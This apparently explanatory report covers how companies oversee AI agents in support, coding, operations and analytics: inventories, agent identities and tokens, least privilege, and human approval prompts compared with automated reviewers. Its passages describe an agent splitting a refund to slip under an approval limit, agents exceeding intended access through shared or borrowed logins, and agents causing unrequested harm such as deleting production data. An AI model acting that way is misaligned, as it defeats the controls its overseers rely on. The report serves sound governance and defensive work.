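# Governing AI agents in customer support, software development, operations and analytics: what companies find hard about oversight

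## What are workplace AI agents, and how were approvals and audits done before them?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools. A language model is the kind of program that runs a chatbot, taking in text and producing text. A tool is any function the model can call, for example to search a database, send an email, make a payment or run a command on a server. Companies now use agents to answer customers, write and repair software, run computer systems and back-office processes, and answer questions about business data. Employees used to do this work, and companies designed their approvals, reviews and audits on the assumption that a person was involved at every step.

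An agent works in a loop. Someone gives a language model a goal, written instructions and a list of tools it may call. The model outputs a request to use one of them, such as looking up an order. Ordinary software runs the lookup and returns the result as text, and the model selects its next action based on that result. The loop ends when the model outputs a message that the task is complete, or when it reaches a limit the developers set, such as a maximum number of rounds. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which sells language models, describes most agents as little more than this loop.

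### Agents, chatbots and scripts

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no consensus on how to define an AI agent, though most definitions include some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* reserves "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents coordinate over longer periods.

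A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, a view OpenAI's *Building agents* shares. A chatbot that misstates the refund policy may mislead a customer, but no money moves until a person acts, whereas an agent with a payment tool moves the money itself. Programs that help a person with a task are closer to agents, and *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) calls them copilots. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a study of software developers by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), likewise did not count a tool that only completes lines of code as an agent.

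A script also acts, but it follows fixed steps. A refund script might pay out whenever an order is under $50 and less than 30 days old, and do nothing otherwise. Anyone who can read the script knows in advance everything it can do. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system in which the model determines the actions, their order and their number during the task. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) makes the same distinction between automation, which executes a task exactly as specified, and autonomy, which lets the agent choose how to act within a frame.

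Many systems fall between the two. Developers can fix the overall sequence in code and let the model fill in certain steps, which Anthropic calls a workflow. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) reports that most of the company deployments observed were mixed in this way. IMDA also separates an agent's freedom to decide how to proceed from what it can access or change. For example, an agent that plans freely may only be able to read files, while one that follows a strict procedure may end by making a bank transfer.

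### Four kinds of work

One task from each area gives an idea of what companies hand over.

- In customer support, a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. The agent reads the order history, checks the policy and issues the refund. If the case is beyond its instructions it hands the customer to a person, a step known as escalation. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists that hand-off among an agent's ordinary tools.
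- In software development, a checkout page crashes when the basket is empty. The agent finds the fault, edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for review before it is merged.
- Operations covers both IT and back-office work. An agent might restart a server that has stopped responding, or match a supplier's invoice to an order and pay it. Such jobs cross several systems with separate records and logins, and *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an update can succeed in one system and fail in the next.
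- In analytics, a sales manager asks why revenue in one region fell last quarter. The agent writes a database query, runs it, does the arithmetic and reports back. It may change nothing in the database, but a wrong figure can still steer a decision, and the query may bring up data that the manager has no right to see.

### The controls companies already had

Accountants call the rules that restrain and check employees internal controls. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets the standard for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book. GAO harmonizes it with the framework of COSO, a committee whose guidance many private companies follow. The Green Book distinguishes preventive controls, which stop an error or fraud before it happens, from detective controls, which find it afterwards. The value of a detective control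 depends on how quickly someone then corrects the problem. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first.

Access rights limit in advance what each employee can do. Employees log in with a credential, meaning a password, key or token that gives its holder access to a system, and each account allows only certain actions. A support clerk, for example, can open orders but cannot edit the payroll. The guiding rule is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. The *least privilege* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes software processes that act on a user's behalf, but most of the routines for applying the rule depend on the user being human. NIST's catalogue of security controls calls for organizations to approve new accounts, review existing ones and notify account managers when a user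 leaves or transfers. It lists shared and anonymous accounts among the types that organizations may wish to prohibit because of the added risk.

Some actions need approval even when the employee has the right access, such as a large purchase that a manager signs off or a payment that a supervisor releases. GAO notes that management may want more than one level of approval for riskier transactions. Under segregation of duties, no one person may both initiate and approve a sensitive action. The State of Arizona's *Internal Controls by Process* (2018) applies this to the state's own payments by barring whoever creates a document from approving it, so the clerk who enters an invoice cannot also release the money. NIST's catalogue, reproduced in STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, applies the same principle to records by separating the staff who administer access from those who administer audit.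 GAO concedes that two employees who collude can get around segregation of duties, and that an office with too few people to divide the work needs some other safeguard.

Software teams have their own version in code review. A developer opens a pull request, and a colleague reads the changed lines, asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. Automated tests usually run alongside the review. Changes to a production system, the live system that customers or staff depend on, go through change management, the process by which a company assesses, approves, schedules and records them. The NIST rule, as reproduced by STIGViewer, lets only qualified and authorized individuals initiate such changes. A planned server restart would typically have a ticket, a time slot and a named engineer, though many companies pre-approve routine restarts.

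Supervisors rarely approved support replies in advance, because customers would not wait for them to read each one. Instead, a team leader usually scored a few of each clerk's past conversations every month for accuracy, tone and compliance with policy. Analysts' figures often got less review, perhaps only a colleague's look at the query.

All of these relied on records. Systems keep logs of logins, changes and payments. Good logs and documents together form an audit trail, which lets a third party reconstruct who did what, when and with whose authority. Periodically, an auditor who took no part in the work samples transactions and traces each one back to its paperwork and approval.

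### One refund, handled by a clerk

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle paid $80 for it. A clerk opens her order under his own login, confirms the date and price, and checks her photograph against the returns policy. He cannot release the money himself, so he fills in a refund form and passes it to his supervisor, who reads it, perhaps asks why the shop is not sending a replacement, and signs. The shop then pays the refund and files the form. Months later, an auditor draws this refund in a sample, finds the form, matches the amount to the payment record, and checks that two different people handled it.

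This is close to the procedure in Lumen Learning's *Cash Disbursements*, a chapter of an accounting course, in which a supervisor approves refund tickets before clerks hand over cash. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Cash Register Theft Schemes* (2024) describes the refund form, which names the amount, the employee and the customer and is kept with the register's records. If a manager handles the return, a second person has to approve it. The office is concerned that an employee can use a false return to cover up money taken from the till.

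### The same refund, handled by an agent

Now the same message goes to an AI agent. It looks up the customer and the order, searches the policy, examines the photograph and checks the stock. There are no kettles left to send, so it uses the payment tool to refund her $80, updates her record, closes the ticket and writes to her. It does all this through an account the company set up for its support software, and it uses the same account for every other conversation it handles.

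The company may require a person to approve the refund. If so, the agent stops before the payment and a supervisor sees an approval prompt, which is a request to allow one action before the agent takes it. The prompt shows an order number, an amount, and buttons to allow or deny the payment. An auditor who later selects this refund for review finds a payment, the name of a software account and a record of the click. If the payment went through but the ticket update failed, the auditor finds less than that, and an agent that retries the whole sequence could pay the customer twice.

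### Where the old assumptions fail

A company can apply all the rules it used for clerks to AI agents and still lose much of the protection, because those rules depended on facts about clerks.

Clerks worked slowly enough that a supervisor could read through their actions. At two minutes each, 40 refunds take 80 minutes to review, but if agents handle 2,000 a day, reviewing them takes about 67 hours, and a refund is only one of half a dozen actions in each conversation. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, expect that the scale and range of automated actions could grow exponentially. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale, and adds that agents' speed makes it hard to stop an unauthorized action before it does harm. Checking a sample afterwards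 is easier to sustain, but a late check is riskier with agents than with clerks. An agent that misreads the returns policy can repeat the mistake in every similar conversation until somebody checks, whereas a clerk's misreading affects only his own refunds.

The clerk was also a known person with one login, one manager and one set of permissions, and the company closed his account when he left. IMDA observes that login systems still generally assume a single, unique individual. They work poorly for an agent that serves many users with different rights or starts other agents to do part of the job. An agent does not resign or change departments, so the events that used to prompt a review of access never occur. Segregation of duties is also harder to interpret. The rule protects the company because a dishonest clerk would need to win over an honest supervisor. If one agent proposes a refund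 and a second agent running on the same model approves it, the log contains two accounts, but both agents may misread the policy in the same way.

Least privilege and change management depend on knowing the steps in advance. A manager can list what a refund clerk needs because the job hardly varies. Anthropic recommends agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or fix a path beforehand, so the manager can't write such a list. Booth and colleagues ask industry, as an open question, how a company should set least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at the time of deployment. An agent with too little access stops at the first unusual case, but broader access gives it more ways to cause harm. A list of permitted actions is also not enough because, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues, the risk of a step depends on the steps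 before it. Sending an email is usually harmless, but it is riskier if the agent has just opened another customer's file. An agent may also have several ways to reach the same result. *AI Agent Systems* warns that companies must enforce approvals and segregation of duties even where an agent could bypass them with a different tool. An agent that needs approval for refunds above $50 might issue two of $40, with no intent to deceive anyone, because it is allowed to make both and together they complete the task.

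How serious this failure is depends on how much the company lets the model decide. A company that fixes the sequence in code and lets the model decide only whether the photograph shows a cracked kettle regains most of the old predictability, but its agent cannot deal with anything unforeseen.

Finally, a signature was supposed to reflect a judgment. The supervisor knew the clerk and could ask him what he had seen, and he filled in the form knowing she would read it. An approval prompt may show her the action with little of what led to it, and any explanation that comes with it is more text from the same model. IMDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially once it has performed reliably. After several hundred correct refunds, the next prompt is easy to approve without reading. Answering many prompts also reduces attention, which is called approval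 fatigue. An auditor who finds the supervisor's name beside the refund cannot tell from the log whether she read the request. A signed paper form had the same limitation, but a supervisor with 40 forms a day had time to read them.

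## Do companies know which agents they run and whose access those agents use?

Many companies cannot list all the AI agents they run. Many agents also work through an employee's login or an account shared by several programs, so the company's records do not identify them. This makes approvals, access reviews and audits harder. For example, a manager cannot set a refund limit for an agent she does not know exists. If an agent makes a payment through a clerk's login, an auditor cannot trace the payment to the agent.

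The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries for a report it published in January 2026. Only 21% said their organizations had a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected their companies to make at least moderate use of agents by 2027. According to Deloitte, which sells advice on AI, mature governance includes clear limits on what an agent may decide alone, real-time monitoring for unusual behavior, and audit trails of the full chain of an agent's actions. Everyone in the sample worked directly on an AI program, so they were well placed to know but were also rating their own work, and the 21% figure may be too high.

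### How sure companies are, and what they find

Several 2026 surveys asked leaders how confident they were in their control over AI, and what controls they had or what had gone wrong. Companies that sell agents or security products paid for most of these surveys.

- The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) comes from an industry body. Token Security, which sells software for managing the logins of programs, commissioned it.
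- Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* covers 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries. Okta sells login and identity software.
- The research firm EMA and the security vendor Cequence surveyed 202 IT and security leaders, whose answers appear in TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds*.
- Zorz (2026), in *AI agent governance has an off switch problem*, reports on 214 leaders whom the survey platform Gather polled in November for NewCore, another security vendor.
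- Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, covers a survey of 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries. Palo Alto Networks sells security software.

| Survey | Stated confidence | What respondents also reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 68% highly confident they can see their agents | 82% discovered unsanctioned "shadow" agents in the past year |
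| Okta | 90% of executives confident they can see the AI tools in use | 52% of workers had used an AI tool without approval |
| TechFinitive, on EMA | 94% confident their agents do not have too much access | 33% give agents least-privilege access |
| Zorz, on Gather | Most of the leaders surest of their control confident they can list every agent | Six in ten of those confident leaders had found an unapproved or unknown agent in the past year |
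| Riley, on Palo Alto Networks | 97% at least somewhat confident they can secure their AI applications and supply chain | 36% can monitor AI behavior in production |

Gather's result is the most telling, because the same people gave both answers. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, if both percentages cover the whole sample, at least half of the respondents were highly confident and had still come across agents they did not know about. Okta's comparison is weaker because its executives and workers did not necessarily belong to the same companies, and the workers were answering about any AI tool, including chatbots. The share of workers who had used an AI tool without approval also ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the United States.

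Companies that never search for unknown agents will report none, so a high rate of discovery may partly reflect careful searching.

Surveys also define agents differently. Okta asked executives about "autonomous systems that can make decisions and take action without human intervention", giving Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples, and 92% reported moderate or widespread use. VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, which draws on five surveys from June 2026, suggests that far fewer companies run programs that act over several steps. In one of the surveys, 71% of respondents said that a quarter or fewer of their "agents" could complete multi-step work alone, and only 10% said that most could.

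*AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports what the security vendor Nudge Security detected at its customers. Among organizations with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44% had more than ten. More than half had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own settings and permissions to check. These counts are more reliable than a leader's estimate because they come from the systems themselves, but they cover only Nudge's customers and the platforms its product can monitor.

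These surveys don't give a reliable rate for companies in general. VentureBeat's respondents chose to take part, and the share allowing or planning unreviewed production changes fell from 75% in its July survey to 56% in August. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, cautions that the shift may not extend to the wider market. The vendors also have an interest in finding problems that their products solve. Still, respondents had little reason to invent weaknesses in their own controls, and surveys with different sponsors found similar gaps. The surveys are good evidence that these gaps are common among the companies that answered, but they cannot show that a company with a better list of agents has fewer incidents.

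### Why the lists are incomplete

Employees build many agents themselves. They can now do this inside project trackers, automation tools and customer relationship management (CRM) systems, which hold sales and customer records. These agents run on the vendor's servers, so software that monitors company laptops doesn't detect them. If an agent has no identity of its own, it won't appear as a separate account in the company's login system either.

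Asking employees to register their agents helps only if they do it. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews with 154 executives by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells AI services. Some organizations still applied reviews designed for six-month IT programs to work that took days, and teams facing a month's wait for a two-week experiment sometimes stopped asking. Okta's workers gave similar reasons for using unapproved tools. Of those who used them, 80% found it easier to use their own accounts, 57% called the approval process too slow or difficult, and only 6% had not known that they needed approval. A longer registration form could therefore lead employees to register fewer agents, making the company's list less accurate.

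Vendors also add agents to products that companies already use. A company may have approved its CRM years ago, when the product only stored records. If the vendor then adds an agent builder, the company gains a new way to act on its customer data without buying anything, so it never does the review that a new purchase would trigger.

Agents can start other agents. A support agent handling a complicated return might start one helper to read the carrier's tracking records and another to draft a letter. Both might finish within a minute, so a monthly inventory would miss them. It makes more sense to list the parent agent and the kinds of helper it may start in the inventory, and to record each helper in the logs.

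Finally, agents can remain after the people responsible for them move on. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports EMA's survey finding that companies had indefinitely paused or abandoned 30% of their agent pilots. They had not fully cleaned up many of those that had credentials and access to production systems. In the same survey, 47% could not reliably inventory their deployed agents. Pogorelec (2026) warns in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that dormant agents keep their access and may still be triggered.

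Companies take more care when they start an agent than when they stop one. The Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security found that 59% clearly document an agent's purpose and 68% review permissions, but only 21% have a formal process for retiring agents. Teams will complete the paperwork to get a new agent, but they have no similar incentive to retire an old one.

### What a register entry should contain

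A register is the company's list of its agents, with enough information about each one for somebody to check or stop it. Okta proposes starting by asking where the agents are, what they can connect to and what they can do. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could confidently answer questions of this kind. The Cloud Security Alliance also asks who is responsible for the agent's actions, who approves changes to its behavior, and who responds when something goes wrong.

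An entry for an agent that handles refunds might look like this.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settles claims for damaged goods |
| Where it runs | The support platform, using an outside vendor's language model |
| Owner and deputy | Head of customer support; support operations manager |
| Acts for | The customer in the open conversation |
| Login | Its own account, with access that expires after ten minutes |
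| Can read | That customer's orders, the returns policy and stock levels |
| Can change | Refunds up to $50, or more with a supervisor's approval |
| Who may edit its instructions | Support operations, with the owner's agreement |
| Agents it may start | One, to read carriers' tracking records |
| How to stop it | The on-call engineer disables its account, without asking first |
| Next review | March 1, or earlier if the owner changes jobs |

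The line about instructions is easy to forget. Access reviews cover permissions, but someone who rewrites the returns policy in the agent's instructions can change thousands of refunds without altering a permission. The purpose line helps in an emergency, because an engineer who doesn't know what the agent was for cannot easily tell a malfunction from normal work.

Choosing an agent's owner is harder than recording a name. The engineer who built a customer support agent knows how it works, but the head of support knows whether customers are getting the right refunds and can decide whether the agent is still worth running. It seems sensible to make the business manager answerable for the agent and to name the engineer separately as the person who fixes it.

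In Gather's survey, companies that named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to be able to cut an agent off in one step. Zorz notes that the survey cannot establish which came first, and a well-organized company may do both. NewCore's chief executive advises recording the owner in the identity provider, the system that issues and cancels logins, because a separate spreadsheet goes out of date when the owner leaves. His rule, "no owner, no credential", would prevent agents without owners, but applied strictly it would also halt a working refund service on the day its manager resigned, unless the company had named a deputy.

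### An agent that logs in as an employee

An agent needs a credential to reach another system. Often an employee grants one by clicking "allow" when a program requests permission to read her email or update her records. The service then issues the program a token under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. An agent may also use an API key, a long secret string it sends with each request.

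If a support clerk builds an agent to work through her refund queue and it uses her access token, the log records each refund under her name. Riley reports that 53% of the organizations in Palo Alto Networks' survey log agent activity under a developer's identity or personal access token. After an incident, investigators must first separate the employee's actions from the agent's.

An agent that uses a clerk's access can reach whatever she can, unless its token grants fewer rights than she has. Her rights cover her whole job, but the agent does only one part of it. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that least privilege breaks down because of this mismatch. In the Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey with the identity vendor Aembit, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need. More than half said that agents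 at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems.

Borrowed logins can also defeat segregation of duties. If the clerk's supervisor builds her own agent to clear the approval queue, the log will show a request from the clerk and an approval from the supervisor, as an auditor would expect, even though no person may have looked at the refund.

To cut this agent off, someone has to find its token and cancel it in every service that accepts it. Suspending the clerk's account would also stop her from working, and it might not cancel tokens that other services have already issued. Markovic reports that Nudge Security's data includes many access grants that remain in place long after the employee stopped using the tool. An agent may also keep its old access when its creator changes roles. Outsiders can exploit such grants, as in the 2025 Salesloft Drift breach, when attackers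 stole tokens that customers had granted to an AI chat tool and used them to take data from hundreds of companies.

### An account that several agents share

An IT department might instead create a service account, an account meant for software, and give the same key to a refund agent, a delivery agent and a complaints agent. The log then shows whether software or a member of staff acted, but not which agent. Each agent could add its own name to its requests, but any other program with the key could add that name too.

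When several agents share an account, it needs enough access for all of them. An agent that handles deliveries can therefore issue refunds, and one that handles refunds can change delivery addresses, even if nobody intended this. If one agent goes wrong, replacing the shared key stops all of them, so an engineer may hesitate while the faulty agent keeps working. If the key never changes, anyone who copied it long ago can still use it. In the Aembit survey, a third of organizations were unsure how often they replaced agents' credentials, and 9% did so rarely or never.

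VentureBeat found that 69% of companies let at least some of their agents share credentials. Of the companies that allowed sharing, 63.5% (47 of 74) had suffered a security incident or near miss, compared with 40.9% (9 of 22) of those where every agent had its own identity with limited access. The difference suggests that sharing may add risk, but the second group is small, and three more affected companies would have raised its rate to 55%. Companies that share credentials may also run more agents or have weaker security in general.

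Agents still shared credentials at 22 of 37 companies that enforce agent permissions, according to the headline of another VentureBeat article that Plumb links to. Even a company that perfectly enforces the limits on a shared account cannot give the agents using it different limits.

EMA's survey found more favorable results. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, 54.5% of organizations said they require and enforce a unique identity for each agent, while another 32.2% said they require one but do not enforce the rule consistently. These figures are hard to reconcile with VentureBeat's 69%. The samples differ, and leaders may answer more positively when asked about company policy than when asked whether any agents share a key.

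### An agent with its own identity

The alternative is to give each agent its own identity and grant it access for one task at a time. An $80 refund for a broken kettle might then go as follows.

1. The customer logs in, so the support platform knows whose orders are relevant.
2. The refund agent proves its identity to the company's identity provider, using a cryptographic key that no other program holds.
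3. The identity provider issues a token that lets the agent read this customer's order for the next ten minutes.
4. The agent asks to pay $80. Because this is above its $50 limit, a supervisor must approve, and the identity provider then issues a second token for that payment alone.
5. The payment system checks the token before it pays, and would reject a different order or a larger amount.
6. The log records the agent, the customer and the supervisor, and both tokens expire.

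An engineer can stop this agent by disabling one identity. The provider then issues it no new tokens, while the delivery and complaints agents keep running. The short token lifetime matters because many systems accept a token until it expires, without checking with the provider that it is still valid. If tokens lasted a month, a disabled agent could keep using those systems for weeks.

Few companies work this way throughout. SecureWorld reports that only 34.2% of organizations in EMA's survey check an agent's authorization when it attempts an action. The others rely on periodic reviews or on permissions set once and left in place. In Gather's survey, only a third limited an agent's permissions to its current task. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs, the interfaces through which programs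 call one another, but four in ten have not yet worked out how those agents log in.

One obstacle is that some older systems accept only a fixed password. Most companies in Gather's survey also ran three or more sign-in methods, so the same agent could appear under a different identity in each system. That helps explain why two in three leaders could not cut an agent off in one step. Palo Alto Networks found that 60% of organizations needed manual work to revoke access for nonhuman identities. It also found that revoking or replacing compromised developer credentials, keys and similar secrets took 2.5 days on average.

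Even when companies limit an agent's access to its task, they still have difficulty predicting what it will need, and tight limits don't prevent poor judgment within them. For example, the payment system can block a refund on the wrong order, but the agent could still approve a refund for a kettle that wasn't broken.

### When the agent can see more than the person asking

A sales manager asks an analytics agent why costs rose in her region. She has no right to see individual salaries, but the agent's account can read the payroll database because the finance team uses the same agent. The agent queries payroll, finds that two senior hires account for most of the increase, and tells her what they earn. The database checked the agent's permissions but not the manager's. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own broad rights on behalf of someone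 who lacks them.

A manager's ordinary question can expose payroll data that the manager isn't allowed to see, even without an attacker or a malfunction. An agent using the manager's own login could not open the payroll table, and this protection is the one real advantage of borrowed access. A company that gives the agent a shared account or a broad identity loses that protection unless it restores the restriction itself.

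Instructing the agent not to discuss salaries with sales staff is weak protection, because the agent still receives the data and might misread the instruction or follow a cleverly worded request. For a similar reason, AWS advises setting security limits outside the agent. Passing the manager's identity with the query is safer, because the database can then return only what both she and the agent may read. OpenAI, which sells agents, likewise advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.

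Some cases remain difficult even then. A manager may be allowed to see each team's total salary cost and headcount, but when a team has only one person, the two figures together reveal that person's salary. Booth and colleagues, in their NIST draft, ask how a company should determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the combined answer. Checking access to each table separately does not answer these questions. It is also not always clear whose access rights should apply. No user is present when an agent prepares a sales report overnight, and if the agent emails the report to 30 people, they may not all have the same access.

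### Work on a common standard

A NIST draft by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from February to April 2026, proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Much of the technology is already available. OAuth can carry permissions, SPIFFE can give a running program a cryptographic identity, and SCIM can help create, update and revoke identities across many systems. Booth and colleagues are less certain how to use these tools for agents, and ask whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, how a person should delegate authority to an agent, and how to tie an agent's action to the human approval behind it.

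The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the program entry for a November conference talk on NIST's next steps. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. Its initial scope covers agents inside an organization that can control both the agents and the systems they use. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as an AI agent that a customer sends to ask for a refund.

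## Does it work to ask a person to approve each action?

Asking a person to approve each action works poorly when requests come often. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, fewer than one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. An automated reviewer, a program that judges an agent's actions in place of a person, blocked almost nine in ten. Anthropic, which sells both the agent and the reviewer, ran the experiment, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. The gap is still too large to dismiss, and other studies also find that people approve many requests without looking closely. People seem to do better when they get few requests and can see what each one would do. Almost all the evidence comes from software development, so applying it to refunds or invoices requires some inference.

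### How approval prompts work and why they multiply

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, its coding agent, Claude Code, has a manual mode that stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Shell commands are typed instructions that tell a computer to do things like copy data, install software or delete a folder. The developer reads the proposed action and allows or refuses it, and can also tell the agent not to ask again about commands of that kind. After a refusal, the agent usually tries something else.

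Suppose an agent is repairing the checkout page that crashes when the basket is empty. It edits a file, runs the tests, installs a missing package, reruns the tests, corrects a second file and runs the tests again. That small repair takes six approvals, and a job of several hours can take hundreds. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that a developer can't start a large task and walk away if every file change and command needs her permission.

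Many approval prompts also give the user too little information to judge the action. Most prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. These reports show how approval fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people file them after something has gone wrong.

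A sandbox is an isolated area in which the agent can act freely. It reduces the number of approval requests because the agent needs approval only for actions that reach outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of its own use, OpenAI counts 9,280 of 10,000 actions inside the sandbox, which leaves 720 for somebody to approve. That is still a lot to read, and somebody also has to configure the sandbox for each new tool or network connection.

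### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the August announcement of a switch to automated review. But they reject 39% of plans, the outlines the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic infers that many users click through permission prompts by reflex.

The 97% figure alone cannot establish that. Most requests are routine, and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them. In OpenAI's snapshot, an automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 713 of the 720 requests, about 99%. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, because a developer may reject a plan just to get a different design. Still, it suggests that people engage with proposals they can read and have opinions about. In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users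 interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work about half the time, mostly with corrections after it had finished a turn.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that prompts fail as a control, since a developer who approves every action in advance doesn't review any of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some time, 62% had switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

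A company that requires approval for every command may therefore get less review than one that requires it for only a few. The developers who find the prompts most tiresome can easily turn them off, and the written policy will still require approval.

### An experiment with a planted command

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with the decisions of auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands.

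Testers blocked 143 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human approval to auto mode would have helped little, because the testers missed most of the commands that auto mode missed. Auto mode let 116 through, and the testers caught only six of those, or about 5%. If the two kinds of error had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16. Using both would have required every tester to keep answering every prompt, and would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

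Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different testers, and those who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the others. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only some of the misses, because testers missed about five in six commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions or more breaks would probably not have solved the problem.

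### How much weight the experiment can bear

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer, because its agents do more work when nobody has to stop and approve each action. The company reports in the same announcement that auto mode users produce about 25% more pull requests.

The test setting may also have made people less careful. The testers had no code, customers or job at risk, and a bad command in a study environment might reasonably have seemed harmless. In a survey of software practitioners about permission requests, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) found that 82% were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. About 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But people often take more care than usual when they know somebody is evaluating them.

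Developers working on their own systems probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would need to catch more than six times that share to match auto mode. Even if real stakes tripled the 13.6% rate, people would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

The 89% figure also doesn't show how often the reviewer blocks actions it should allow. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff. That rate is low, but it comes from people whose work the reviewer's designers know well.

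Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

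This comparison covers real work but is observational. Developers chose their mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest jobs, which would raise the rate of harm under manual approval however well they read the prompts. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If auto mode led to more false alarms, the extra harmless sessions would lower its percentage without reducing harm. The field data make it less likely that auto mode does worse than manual approval in practice, but they don't show how much better it does.

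In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary with the same title as the announcement, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that automated review works better than constantly asking a person for confirmation. But he notes that auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. For protection, he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

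### How an automated reviewer decides

In auto mode, Claude Code sends only some actions to its reviewer, a second language model. The agent may read and search files and edit project files without review, since developers can inspect and reverse those edits later. The user's narrow rules still apply, but auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Most other actions go to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

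That model works in two stages. First it quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, leaning toward blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the same information before making a final decision. In Anthropic's early tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4% for both stages together. However, using both stages also let a few additional dangerous actions through.

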